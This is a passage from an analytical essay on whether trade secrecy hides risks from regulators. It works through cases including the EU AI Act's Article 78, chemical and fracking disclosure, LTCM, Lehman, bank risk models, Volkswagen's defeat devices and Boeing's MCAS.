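A firm will report more freely if it trusts the regulator to keep its secrets. But under *Monsanto*, a regulator that promises secrecy without qualification may have to compensate the firm if it later publishes evidence of a danger that the public ought to know about. Musser therefore suggests that governments avoid promising continued secrecy when they require reports as a condition of a benefit, such as a licence. Some scholars object that the government may not make a firm give up its property rights in return for a licence.

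The 1978 pesticide amendments allowed the EPA to publish safety data but generally protected manufacturing and quality-control processes, so firms knew in advance which information might become public. This compromise works only where evidence of danger can be disclosed without revealing the method. It would fail in the battery example, because the charging rate at which cells catch fire is both evidence of danger and part of the method.

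### Article 78 of the EU AI Act

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires everyone who applies the Act, including the European Commission and national authorities, to protect the trade secrets they receive, such as source code. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" to assess an AI system's risk and exercise their powers. They must store the data securely and delete it once they no longer need it.

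Gauci, in *Secrecy Without Oversight*, argues that the Act's secrecy rules favour companies. The Act does not define "strictly necessary", and Gauci expects authorities to face a heavy burden of justification while companies can claim secrecy with little evidence. A company could then redact documents or refuse to hand them over, and the authority would have to go to court before it could examine them. Gauci proposes giving companies 30 days to substantiate a claim, after which the authority would automatically get access in a secure setting.

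A defender of Article 78 can reply that it imposes a duty on officials and gives companies no right to refuse them. Confidentiality under the article must also protect the effective implementation of the Act, particularly through inspections, investigations and audits, so a company that used secrecy to obstruct an inspection would be undermining one of the article's stated purposes. Secret data can also meet the strict necessity test, for example when an authority cannot assess a risk without the source code.

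The reply is convincing where an authority knows what it is looking for, but less so for an unfamiliar technology, because the authority may be unable to show that it needs a document it has not seen. This is harder still for systemic risks. One company's list of software components may seem irrelevant to the risk of its own system, and become important only when an authority compares it with other companies' lists. The duty to delete data could also remove the older records that an authority would need to notice a gradual change.

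European courts may settle such disputes in the authorities' favour. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a credit-scoring company that had relied on trade secrecy to avoid explaining an automated decision. By Gauci's account, the ruling means that a supervisory authority or a court, rather than the company, must weigh secrecy against disclosure. Gauci thinks this contradicts Article 78, but judges could equally use the ruling to interpret the article. However, the case concerned one person's rights under data protection law, so it does not establish how much an authority may demand when investigating a danger to a whole market.

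Article 78 is fairly permissive about sharing information. European authorities can still exchange it and issue warnings, and they can share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it.

### Chemicals

The chemical industry has lawfully kept information secret for decades, so it offers a test of whether secrecy keeps regulators from seeing risks. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must notify the EPA before it manufactures a new chemical. The company tells the agency what the chemical is but may claim the identity as confidential, in which case the public list shows only a generic name.

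The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that about 95% of the notices companies submitted to the EPA for new chemicals contained some information claimed as confidential. That figure covers all kinds of information, and the EPA could read all of it. The same report found that only about 15% of the notices included any health or safety test data. The EPA therefore knew the identities of many new chemicals but had little evidence of their effects on people. Where companies had run no tests, ending confidentiality would not have given the agency that evidence.

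Secrecy did keep the information from others who might have helped. Outside toxicologists could not easily study a chemical whose identity they did not know, and before 2016 the law generally prevented the EPA from sharing confidential information with state regulators. Congress amended the law that year:

- Companies must justify most confidentiality claims when they make them, and most claims expire after ten years unless the company renews them.
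- The EPA must review claims to keep the identity of a chemical on the market secret, along with at least a quarter of most other claims, generally within 90 days.
- State, tribal and local governments can obtain confidential information if they agree to protect it, and so can doctors and emergency workers who need it.

The amended law kept the EPA's existing power to disclose confidential information when necessary to protect health or the environment from an unreasonable risk. In 2019 the agency counted 40,655 chemicals in active commercial use and publicly identified 32,898 of them. It listed the other 7,757, or 19%, under generic names. This was early in the reform, before the EPA had reviewed most of the older confidentiality claims, so the figure does not show how many claims would survive review.

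Oil and gas companies pump fracturing fluids, which are mixtures of water, sand and chemicals, into rock to release the fuel. In 2005 Congress exempted fracturing from the federal rules on underground injection unless companies used diesel, so the EPA did not routinely collect information about the fluids under those rules. Many states instead had operators report the fluids' ingredients to a public website, FracFocus, but let them withhold trade secrets.

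In 2015 the EPA analysed more than 39,000 of these reports, covering wells fractured between January 2011 and February 2013. Operators had withheld the identity of 11% of the ingredients they listed, but because each report lists many ingredients, more than 70% of the reports had at least one missing. State officials who relied on the website saw the same incomplete records as the public. If hundreds of wells contained the same harmful ingredient under a vague generic name, nobody could have discovered this by comparing the reports.

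Some hydraulic fracturing companies did not know the full contents of the fluids they pumped. Democratic members of a congressional committee reported in 2011 that fracturing companies had used 279 products with at least one secret component between 2005 and 2009. In most cases, the companies said they had bought the product ready-made and the supplier had not told them everything in it. A regulator that questioned only those companies could therefore have received honest answers without learning what the secret components were.

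A regulator could still obtain much of the information if it had the legal power and asked the right company. When the EPA began a national study of fracturing and drinking water in 2010, it requested data from nine fracturing service companies. Eight agreed to cooperate, and the agency subpoenaed the ninth, Halliburton. Hattingh notes that several states also allow officials to challenge a company's secrecy claims.

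To find out whether fracturing had contaminated a well, investigators needed to know both the ingredients of the fracturing fluid and what the well water contained before drilling began. Often nobody had tested the water beforehand. In its final assessment in 2016, the EPA concluded that fracturing could affect drinking water in some circumstances, but that gaps in the data made it impossible to estimate how often this happened nationally.

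## Hidden positions and risk models in finance

Hedge funds are investment funds for institutions and wealthy people, and they face fewer rules than most funds. They have good reason to hide what they own, because anyone who knows a fund's positions can copy them, or trade against the fund when it has to sell. Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), an American hedge fund that nearly failed in 1998, told its lenders unusually little, and the scale of its trading surprised both them and the government. The official inquiries blamed the lenders more than the fund's secrecy, and one regulator had received the fund's accounts six months before the crisis.

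### The near-collapse of Long-Term Capital Management

Much of LTCM's trading was a bet that the price gap between similar assets, such as a safe bond and a slightly riskier one, would shrink. The profit on each trade was small, so the fund borrowed heavily to make the trades worthwhile. GAO's *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a study by Congress's audit agency, puts the fund's leverage at about 28 to 1 at the end of 1997. The fund had $28 of assets for every dollar of its own capital, so a fall of less than 4% in their value would have wiped out the capital.

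By the end of August 1998 LTCM also held derivatives, mostly tied to interest rates and share prices, with a notional value of about $1.4 trillion. Notional value is the amount used to calculate a contract's payments, and is usually much more than either side could lose. The fund had over 20,000 transactions with more than 75 counterparties, the banks and securities firms on the other side of its trades.

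On 17 August Russia devalued the rouble and suspended payments on some of its debt. Investors around the world rushed into the safest assets, and the gaps that LTCM had expected to shrink widened. The fund lost $1.8 billion that month, according to *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, which consisted of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and two market regulators. That left LTCM with $2.3 billion of capital supporting more than $125 billion of assets, a ratio of over 50 to 1. The fund was making much the same bet in every country where it traded, although it and its lenders had thought that trading in so many countries spread its risks well.

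The Fed's main worry was how a default by LTCM would affect markets. All the fund's counterparties would try to sell its collateral and replace their contracts at the same time, when markets already had few buyers. Prices would fall further, and firms that had never dealt with LTCM would lose money too. The Fed was less worried about the lenders themselves. The 17 largest counterparties might have lost $3 billion to $5 billion in total, but regulators did not think this would bankrupt any of the major ones. Fourteen banks and securities firms met at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York on 23 September and agreed to put about $3.6 billion into the fund in return for 90% of it.

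### What lenders and regulators knew

GAO found that LTCM's lenders did not fully know the size of its positions until days before it was due to collapse. The fund gave them balance sheets and income statements, which did not show how concentrated its bets were. LTCM officials said that some firms had declined its business because they believed it would not tell them enough about its strategies. Others lent anyway and assumed the best, although the simplest theory of disclosure predicts that an audience will assume the worst of a silent firm. These lenders were impressed by the fund's partners, who included a former vice chairman of the Fed and two Nobel laureates, and they were competing for profitable business after several good years.

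GAO concluded that LTCM grew so large primarily because its lenders failed to enforce their own standards. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets gave secrecy somewhat more weight, attributing the weak monitoring partly to the fund's minimal disclosure and calling its opaqueness an important part of the story. The two accounts are compatible, since LTCM could withhold information from a lender only if the lender agreed to do business without it.

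The government had left the supervision of hedge funds largely to their lenders. Days before officials visited LTCM, the Fed's chairman, Alan Greenspan, told Congress that the firms lending to hedge funds regulated them strongly. Regulators did nonetheless receive some information, which GAO described agency by agency:

| Regulator | What it received before the crisis | Why the danger did not stand out |
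|---|---|---|
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets | LTCM's accounts for 1997, and daily reports on some of its futures positions | Staff looked for fraud and manipulation, and had no power to limit the fund's risks |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets | LTCM's quarterly list of shares, and securities firms' voluntary reports of their 20 largest derivatives exposures | The list covered only shares, and the voluntary reports did not routinely name counterparties and left out well-secured ones such as LTCM |
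| Federal Reserve and other bank regulators | Banks' quarterly accounts, and a Fed survey of large banks' dealings with hedge funds | The accounts did not name borrowers, and the Fed did not check the banks' answers to the survey |

LTCM's 1997 accounts, which the CFTC received in March 1998, showed leverage of 28 to 1 and derivatives with a notional value of more than $1 trillion. CFTC staff reviewed them along with the statements of more than 1,000 other funds and found no breach of the rules. The leverage did not look extraordinary. Goldman Sachs had a ratio of 34 to 1 in 1998, Merrill Lynch 30 to 1 and Lehman Brothers 28 to 1, although the SEC considered such firms' assets less volatile than LTCM's. To see why 28 to 1 was more dangerous at LTCM, an official would have needed to know what the fund had bought and who else had bought it.

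None of the agencies thought its information important enough to share. GAO doubted that sharing would have been sufficient, because regulators measured each lender's exposure after subtracting collateral. Suppose 20 banks each lend a fund $100 million against $100 million of bonds. Each bank can truthfully report a net exposure of zero, and the 20 reports add up to zero, yet a default would put $2 billion of bonds on the market at once. GAO thought regulators would have been more likely to see the problem if they had combined the gross figures across banks and securities firms.

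LTCM held facts about the danger that nobody else had, but this is the only premise of the argument against secrecy that clearly holds in this case. Even the fund knew less than it thought, because its models underestimated how much it could lose.

The LTCM case gives little support to the premise that secrecy kept the facts from regulators. The CFTC had the fund's accounts and could have asked for more. It was the only agency with jurisdiction over LTCM, according to GAO's *Responses to Questions Concerning Long-Term Capital Management and Related Events* (2000), and it had the authority to audit the fund's records. It did not send auditors until several days after LTCM described its positions to the Fed and the Treasury on 20 September. The Fed lacked access to the fund's books because it had no legal authority over a hedge fund.

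Officials might also have pieced the positions together from the lenders' records. The SEC tried something like this in August 1998. After hearing of LTCM's troubles from market participants, it asked the brokers it regulated about their exposure to hedge funds. Their answers suggested that any dealings with LTCM were through affiliated companies, which the SEC had no power to supervise. At four large securities firms, the share of assets held outside the regulated broker rose from 22% in 1994 to 41% in 1998.

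The CFTC's reading of the accounts suggests that regulators would not have recognised the danger even if they had known all of LTCM's positions. Fed and Treasury officials did grasp the scale of the problem at the briefing on 20 September, but by then they knew that the fund was close to failure and that markets were in turmoil. The same briefing in March, when they still trusted the lenders to restrain hedge funds, might have alarmed them much less.

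### AIG and Lehman Brothers

In 2008 the insurer AIG needed a government rescue, largely because of its credit default swaps. The seller of such a swap promises to compensate the buyer if a borrower or a security defaults, much as an insurer would. But Congress had exempted most swaps from regulation in 2000, so state insurance regulators could not supervise AIG's, according to Insurance Journal's (2011) account of the official inquiry into the crisis. AIG did not have to record its swaps in any central register, so no official could look up how many banks were relying on it for payment. GAO (2009) told Congress that the regulatory system had not been designed for such large and interconnected institutions.

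AIG had a federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to explain the crisis, criticised the company for selecting a weak regulator. The office's acting director told the Senate in 2009 that the agency had failed to foresee how far the swaps concentrated risk. The commission found that AIG's senior managers did not know the terms and risks of the company's derivatives either. A duty to report the swaps would have revealed the contracts, but AIG's management could not have supplied an accurate assessment of the risk.

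Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt on 15 September 2008, did hide some of its leverage from regulators. *The Role of the Accounting Profession in Preventing Another Financial Crisis* (Valukas, 2011), by the lawyer who examined the bankruptcy for the court, describes how Lehman made its leverage look lower at the end of each quarter. In an ordinary "repo", a bank raises cash by selling assets that it agrees to buy back shortly afterwards. Accountants treat this as a loan, so the assets stay on the bank's balance sheet. In the deals it called Repo 105, Lehman handed over assets worth at least 105% of the cash it received. According to the examiner's report, as quoted by Institutional Investor, accounting rules then let Lehman treat the deal as a sale and remove the assets from its balance sheet.

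Lehman moved $38.6 billion off its balance sheet in this way at the end of 2007, and about $50 billion at the end of each of the next two quarters. It did not tell the public or, according to the examiner's full report, its regulators. Valukas thought that honest disclosure might have given regulators "a fighting chance" to arrange a less disruptive outcome, but he did not conclude that they could have prevented the collapse.

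Regulators already knew that Lehman's published figure for its liquidity pool was misleading. The pool was the cash and easily sold assets Lehman was supposed to keep in reserve for a crisis. On 10 September 2008, Lehman announced a pool of about $41 billion. Two days later, it had less than $2 billion that it could readily turn into cash, because it had already pledged or deposited much of the rest with other banks. Anton Valukas, Lehman's bankruptcy examiner, found that Lehman had not tried to hide this from the SEC or the Fed. Both disagreed with how Lehman counted the pool, and the New York Fed subtracted pledged assets in its own calculations, but neither made Lehman correct the public figure.

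The SEC also knew that Lehman was breaking its own risk limits and "simply acquiesced", the examiner testified (*SEC knew Lehman broke own risk rules*, Los Angeles Times, 2010). From March 2008, the SEC and the New York Fed had teams inside the firm. Officials were getting a great deal of information even though, as Abbe and colleagues rightly note, no rule required Lehman to report its leverage and exposures to a regulator, since the SEC supervised the parent company under a voluntary programme.

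The Fed and the SEC disagreed about who was responsible for using the information about Lehman. Bernanke, the Fed's chairman at the time of the collapse, said in *Lessons from the failure of Lehman Brothers* (2010) that the Fed "was not Lehman's supervisor". The SEC's chairman in 2008 told Valukas that the agency's authority covered only Lehman's brokerage subsidiary. His successor accepted more of the blame, calling the SEC's programme "flawed in its design" and saying that it had never been properly staffed, according to ThinkAdvisor's *In Exclusive Interview Harry Markopolos Warns Against Off Balance Sheet Accounting* (2010).

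The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission treated opacity as one of several causes of the wider crisis, along with excessive borrowing and risky investments. It found that officials lacked a clear grasp of the financial system in large part because key markets were not transparent. Officials thought banks had spread their risks when they had concentrated them. A month before Lehman failed, the New York Fed was still trying to find out what exposures the firm's more than 900,000 derivatives contracts had created. Yet the commission rejected the view that regulators had been powerless, concluding that they had "ample power in many arenas" and chose not to use it.

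One commissioner, Peter Wallison, dissented. PropertyCasualty360 (2011) reports that he blamed the long-standing policy of promoting home ownership and argued that the commission had found no evidence that unregulated derivatives contributed significantly to the crisis. If he was right, a complete register of AIG's swaps would have done little to prevent the crisis, but officials could still have used it to see which firms would suffer if AIG failed.

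### Banks' own risk models

Regulators base some rules on banks' proprietary risk models, whereas they do not normally base rules on hedge funds' secret positions. A bank must fund itself partly with capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose money. The riskier its assets, the more capital it needs. Since the international Basel II rules, which many countries adopted from 2007, large banks have been able to estimate the risk of many of their loans themselves, with their supervisor's approval.

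The formula that turns these estimates into a capital requirement is public. For €100 million of loans to companies that fall due in two and a half years on average, the Basel II calculation runs roughly as follows:

1. The bank's model estimates that 1% of the borrowers will default in an average year.
2. The formula converts this into the share that would default in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. With an average rate of 1%, that share is about 14%.
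3. It subtracts the 1% of defaults that the bank should expect anyway and cover from its income, which leaves 13%.
4. It assumes, in this example, that the bank loses 45% of the value of each loan in default. This gives a loss of 5.9% of the whole portfolio.
5. It adds about a quarter because longer loans have more time to deteriorate. The requirement is then 7.4%, or €7.4 million.

If the model had estimated a default rate of 2%, the bank would have needed €9.2 million. A bank short of capital could therefore reduce its capital requirement by finding reasons to use the lower estimate.

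For assets that a bank trades, the model estimates the loss that the bank should exceed in only one ten-day period out of a hundred. Under the rules in force after the 2008 crisis, the bank had to hold capital of at least three times that estimate, plus an amount based on a period of market stress.

Banks keep the details of these models from competitors, but supervisors can examine the models and must approve them before use. Supervisors still find it hard to judge whether the estimates are good. A model may contain thousands of individually defensible choices, and large companies default so rarely that proving an estimate wrong can take many years.

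The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors agree international rules, compared banks' models without publishing them. It gave 15 large banks from nine jurisdictions the same 26 hypothetical portfolios of shares, bonds, currencies and derivatives. Each bank ran them through its own models and reported the results. Since the portfolios were identical, any differences had to come from the models or from how supervisors regulated them. The committee published the results in January 2013. The capital required for the most diversified portfolio ranged from about €13 million at one bank to about €34 million at another.

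Supervisors caused part of that spread, because they could make a bank multiply its estimate by more than three. The test also doesn't identify the right answer, and the bank at €34 million may have been too cautious. Its biggest weakness for detecting systemic risk is that it measures only how much the models disagree. If all 15 models had shared a false assumption, their results would have been close together and looked reassuring. LTCM and its lenders had wrongly agreed that the fund's positions were well diversified.

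The committee also studied real loans at 32 banking groups and found that up to three-quarters of the variation in their average risk estimates reflected differences in what the banks owned. The remaining variation could still move some banks' reported capital ratios as much as two percentage points above or below a 10% benchmark.

### Do banks understate their risks?

Comparing banks' models with each other is not enough to find out whether banks bias their estimates. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016) compared the estimates with what happened to the loans. When Germany introduced Basel II, banks moved to the new system one portfolio at a time, so for a while the same bank had some loans whose capital requirement depended on its own estimates and others still under fixed rules. The bank estimated default risk for both groups, but a low estimate could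 reduce its capital requirement only for the first.

In that first group, actual default rates exceeded the banks' estimates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The estimates for loans under the fixed rules did not fall short in the same way. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated, which suggests that they recognised the risk when setting prices, even though it did not appear in the figures they gave their supervisor. The shortfall could also have arisen because the models were new and the 2008 crisis produced unusually many defaults. But the crisis also affected the loans under fixed rules, and it does not explain why banks had priced the other loans as riskier from the start.

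Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared different banks' estimates of the chance that the same company would default. They used American syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to one company under a single agreement and each makes its own estimate. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risks. Across a portfolio, the difference in estimated default probability could reach one percentage point, enough to raise a bank's main capital ratio by up to 33%, for example from 9% to 12%.

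The pattern held when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, so some banks' habitually optimistic methods do not fully explain it. It was stronger for larger, riskier and more opaque loans, where a low risk estimate saves more capital or is harder to challenge. Poorly capitalised banks' estimates also explained less of the variation in the interest rates on their loans.

Both studies relied on confidential records that banks had given to public authorities, so supervisors already had the evidence of under-reporting. Finding it required comparing loans across banks or following them until they defaulted. Secrecy did keep most outside researchers from doing this analysis sooner.

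Regulators have since reduced their dependence on the models. In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on an "output floor" for a bank's total risk-weighted assets, the figure on which its capital requirement depends. A bank's own models cannot reduce this total below 72.5% of what the standard rules would give. The EU began to phase in the floor in January 2025 and plans to reach the full level in 2030. A supervisor can apply the floor without understanding the bank's models. However, the standard rules distinguish less finely between safe and risky loans, so a bank with unusually safe loans may need more capital than its risks justify and will have less reason to prefer such loans.

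### Confidential reports from hedge funds

After LTCM's near-collapse, the President's Working Group on Financial Markets recommended that hedge funds publish quarterly reports with better measures of their market risk, but without revealing their strategies or positions. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 instead required confidential reporting to regulators. Since 2012, managers of private funds with at least $150 million in assets have had to file Form PF, which the SEC and CFTC designed together. The largest hedge fund managers file every quarter and report their funds' borrowing, broad exposures and main counterparties.

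The law generally exempts the forms from freedom of information requests, and explicitly protects trading strategies, research methods and software. The SEC shares the data with the council of regulators that watches for threats to the whole financial system. This does much to solve the problem that the CFTC and SEC had in 1998, when each saw a different part of LTCM. Economists at the Fed and the Treasury have also used the forms to study hedge funds' role in the March 2020 turmoil in the US government debt market.

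But the quarterly reports are too slow for a crisis. Managers have 60 days after the end of a quarter to file. LTCM went from the Russian default to its rescue in just over five weeks, so a form covering those weeks would not have been due until late November. A 2023 amendment requires large hedge fund managers to report certain events within 72 hours, including a loss of 20% or more over ten business days. LTCM lost 44% of its capital in August 1998 and would probably have had to report before the end of the month under this rule.

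The form also leaves out investors who are not private fund managers. Archegos, a firm that managed one man's fortune, did not have to file. It used swaps with several banks to build huge positions in a few companies. None of the banks knew the total, since each knew only its own contracts and Archegos lied about what it held elsewhere. When Archegos collapsed in March 2021, the banks lost more than $10 billion, including about $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse.

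In 2024 the SEC and CFTC adopted further amendments to Form PF that require more detail on funds' exposures, counterparties and structure. Supporters argue that regulators cannot trace connections between funds and banks without this detail. Fund managers reply that the form is expensive to complete, that officials make little use of the data they already receive, and that a database of the industry's positions would attract hackers. In September 2025 the agencies delayed the new requirements for a third time, until 1 October 2026, while they reviewed the form.

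Fund managers have some reason to doubt that regulators would use the data, since the CFTC had LTCM's accounts in 1998 and did nothing with them. But the CFTC had no duty to look for systemic risk then, whereas regulators collect Form PF for that purpose. Hacking would be less of a worry if regulators could compute industry totals from encrypted data, without holding each fund's figures.

### Inspecting trading code

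In 2015, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) proposed Regulation AT, for "automated trading". By then, computer programs placed a large share of orders in futures markets, and a fault in one could move prices within seconds. The proposal would have required certain trading firms to test their programs, install controls and keep a copy of their source code. The CFTC and the Justice Department could have inspected the code without a subpoena, like a firm's other business records.

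The CFTC argued that source code records how a firm decides to trade. Investigators reconstructing a market disruption need the version that was running at the time, which a firm might later change or lose. Officials could already inspect order and transaction records, some of which are also commercially sensitive, so the agency saw access to code as an extension of an existing power.

Trading firms objected that their code was their most valuable secret. A competitor could copy a firm's strategy from its code, but could only guess at it from a list of last month's trades. The firms feared leaks and cyberattacks, and hackers had recently stolen more than 21 million people's records from the US government's personnel office. J. Christopher Giancarlo, a CFTC commissioner who opposed the plan, argued that the government should have to obtain a subpoena, which a firm can challenge before handing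 anything over.

In November 2016, the CFTC offered a compromise under which staff would need either a subpoena or a special request approved by the commissioners to inspect trading code. This ruled out casual inspection by junior staff, but critics still objected that the special request bypassed the subpoena process. The agency withdrew the whole proposal in June 2020. That December, it adopted three broad principles that make futures exchanges responsible for rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading. The CFTC gave up routine access to code but can still subpoena it in an investigation.

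Regulators might have learned less from routine access than either side supposed. In August 2012 Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes after a technician failed to copy a new program to one of its eight servers. That server ran an obsolete function and sent millions of unintended orders. An inspector who read only the new program could easily have missed the danger, because the immediate fault was in how Knight had installed it.

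Reading firms' programs one by one would also be a poor way to discover that several will sell at the same moment. An exchange could test for that more directly by adapting the Basel Committee's method. It could give every firm the same simulated fall in prices, record what each program sells, and add up the orders. The firms would reveal how their programs respond to that fall but could keep the code secret.

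## Concealment and delegated inspection in cars and aircraft

A firm may lawfully withhold facts that no rule requires it to report, or it may deceive the regulator by hiding or misstating facts it must report. If the regulator delegates inspection to the firm's own staff, facts can also stay inside the firm without anyone refusing a request or lying. The regulator is equally uninformed in each case, but the remedies differ. A wider reporting duty does little to stop a firm that is already breaking the law or to help a regulator that has too few people to read the reports.

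Volkswagen's diesel cars are a fairly pure case of deception. Lawful secrecy, deception and delegation all contributed to the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, and investigators still disagree about how much each mattered.

### What the emissions test measured

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage lungs and help to form smog. When Volkswagen began selling a new generation of "clean diesel" cars in the United States in 2008, the federal limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.07 grams per mile. Manufacturers tested their own cars and sent the results to the EPA, which repeated the test on a sample of models. In the test, a driver runs the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a published sequence of speeds, while instruments analyse the exhaust. Using the same sequence for every car makes the results comparable, but it also means manufacturers know exactly how the car will be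 driven.

Volkswagen's engine software detected laboratory tests and ran the pollution controls fully during them, but much less in ordinary driving. The EPA's laboratory measurements were therefore accurate but gave it almost no information about the cars' emissions on the road.

Trade secret law did not entitle Volkswagen to hide this software function. US law already banned "defeat devices", features that weaken pollution controls in normal use, and required manufacturers to describe any software function that reduced the controls. The EPA could have asked for more detail about the software but did not routinely read the code. An inspector who read it might still have missed the problem, because engine software has thousands of adjustable settings and the technical documentation labelled this function as if it concerned engine noise.

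Secrecy was a bigger obstacle for outsiders. US copyright law made it legally risky for owners and researchers to get around the digital locks on car software. In July 2015 the EPA opposed an exemption because it feared that owners would alter their engines in ways that increased pollution. The Library of Congress granted one that October, after the Volkswagen emissions scandal broke.

### Measurement on the road

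The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to run the tests that exposed Volkswagen. The council expected American diesels to be clean and hoped to use the results to persuade European governments that strict limits were achievable. The engineers put portable instruments in three cars and drove them around California, taking one to Seattle and back.

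The university published the results in May 2014. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed laboratory tests by the state's regulator, the California Air Resources Board. The researchers found this gap between road and laboratory results without access to the software.

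They could not explain the gap, however, and Volkswagen took advantage of that by telling the EPA and California that technical faults and unusual driving conditions were to blame. In December 2014 it recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update, but California tested the updated cars the following spring and found that they still emitted far too much. Volkswagen offered further explanations until the regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models. It admitted the deception on 3 September 2015, about 16 months after the university's results came out. The company later said that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

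Outside measurement was thus a good substitute for access for determining whether the cars were polluting too much. To find out why they were, the regulators needed either the design or a confession, and they got the confession because they could stop Volkswagen from selling cars. Contag and colleagues showed in 2017 that a skilled reader could have found the reason from the design alone. They obtained copies of engine software without the manufacturers' help, wrote a program to search them for signs of test detection, and found such signs in about 400 of more than 900 versions.

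Whether high emissions are legal can also depend on the reason for them. European law lets manufacturers reduce pollution controls when necessary to protect the engine from damage, and many manufacturers gave this reason for doing so in cool weather. Regulators cannot tell from a road measurement whether the reduction is really needed to protect the engine. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exception cannot cover a device that would have to operate for most of the year.

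The case supports the premise that firms hold the decisive facts about their own risks. It gives weaker support to the premise that secrecy keeps those facts from regulators, because the facts were hidden by a crime rather than by legal protection for secrets. It counts against the premise that regulators have no adequate substitute for firms' own information, since a small university team supplied most of what they needed.

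Europe's experience also counts against the premise that regulators would have recognised the danger if they had known the facts. In 2011 the European Commission's research centre reported that diesel cars tested on the road emitted two to four times the permitted nitrogen oxides. In 2017 a European Parliament inquiry criticised the Commission and national governments, which had known of such gaps for years but had not searched for defeat devices. A gap of that size could be explained innocently, however, because a short and gentle laboratory test understates what any engine emits on a steep motorway. American regulators had less excuse to be surprised by a defeat device, because in 1998 the EPA had settled with seven makers of truck engines over software that raised emissions on the highway. West Virginia University developed portable instruments as part of the response.

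### The law after Volkswagen

US law already banned what Volkswagen did, so the main changes there were in enforcement. The EPA announced in September 2015 that it would add tests that manufacturers could not predict. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. A German court convicted four former managers of fraud in May 2025 and sent two of them to prison.

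The EU changed its rules more. Since September 2017, new car models have had to pass an emissions test on public roads as well as one in the laboratory. In the road test, cars could at first emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, and can now emit 1.1 times the limit. Manufacturers must also explain to the approval authority, in confidence, any function that changes how the pollution controls work. Since 2020, national authorities have had to check cars already on sale, and the Commission can run its own tests and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car. The next set of standards, Euro 7, applies to new models from 29 November 2026 and requires cars to monitor their own exhaust emissions.

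These rules combine outside measurement with confidential access to the design. Regulators had been too open about the test, so the rules also keep manufacturers from knowing it in advance.

### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

Two almost new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. That month, governments grounded the 387 aircraft of this type in airline fleets worldwide, all of which had the same flaw.

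The fullest account of the 737 MAX's development is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. Boeing wanted a more fuel-efficient aircraft quickly, to compete with Airbus, so it put larger engines on the existing 737. The engines had to sit further forward and higher, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too great, the wings stop producing enough lift.

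Boeing's answer was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. On both fatal flights, that sensor gave a false high reading and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight.

Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. In March 2016, it extended the system to low speeds because the aircraft did not handle well enough as it approached a stall. The largest movement MCAS could make in one activation rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

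Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS within four seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine other aviation authorities, explains the reasoning. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so four seconds of movement would total a little over one degree, which a pilot should be able to correct. At that rate, if a pilot took ten seconds to respond, the redesigned system would reach its full 2.5 degrees.

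Boeing had evidence that ten seconds was possible. The House committee compared what Boeing's staff knew with what they passed on to the FAA:

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA learned |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation, and found the result "catastrophic" | The committee found no evidence that Boeing told it |
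| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because a "new function" might mean more certification work and pilot training | The committee had no evidence that anyone told it about this reasoning |
| December 2015 | An engineer with delegated FAA powers asked whether one faulty sensor could trigger MCAS | Boeing did not pass on the concern |
| March 2016 | Managers approved the stronger version | FAA officials who agreed, hours later, to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual did not know about the redesign |
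| June 2016 | After a test flight, staff raised concerns about faulty sensor data and repeated activation | Boeing did not pass on the concerns |

The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

### Withholding, fragmentation or lack of expertise

The House committee blames a "culture of concealment" at Boeing, along with weak oversight by the FAA. The committee's clearest example is a cockpit alert meant to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing learned in August 2017 that the alert did not work on more than 80% of the aircraft, and planned to fix it in 2020. It did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the first crash, and delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault in the meantime. The FAA later told the committee that safety rules did not require the alert, but that Boeing had to install a working one because it was part of the approved design.

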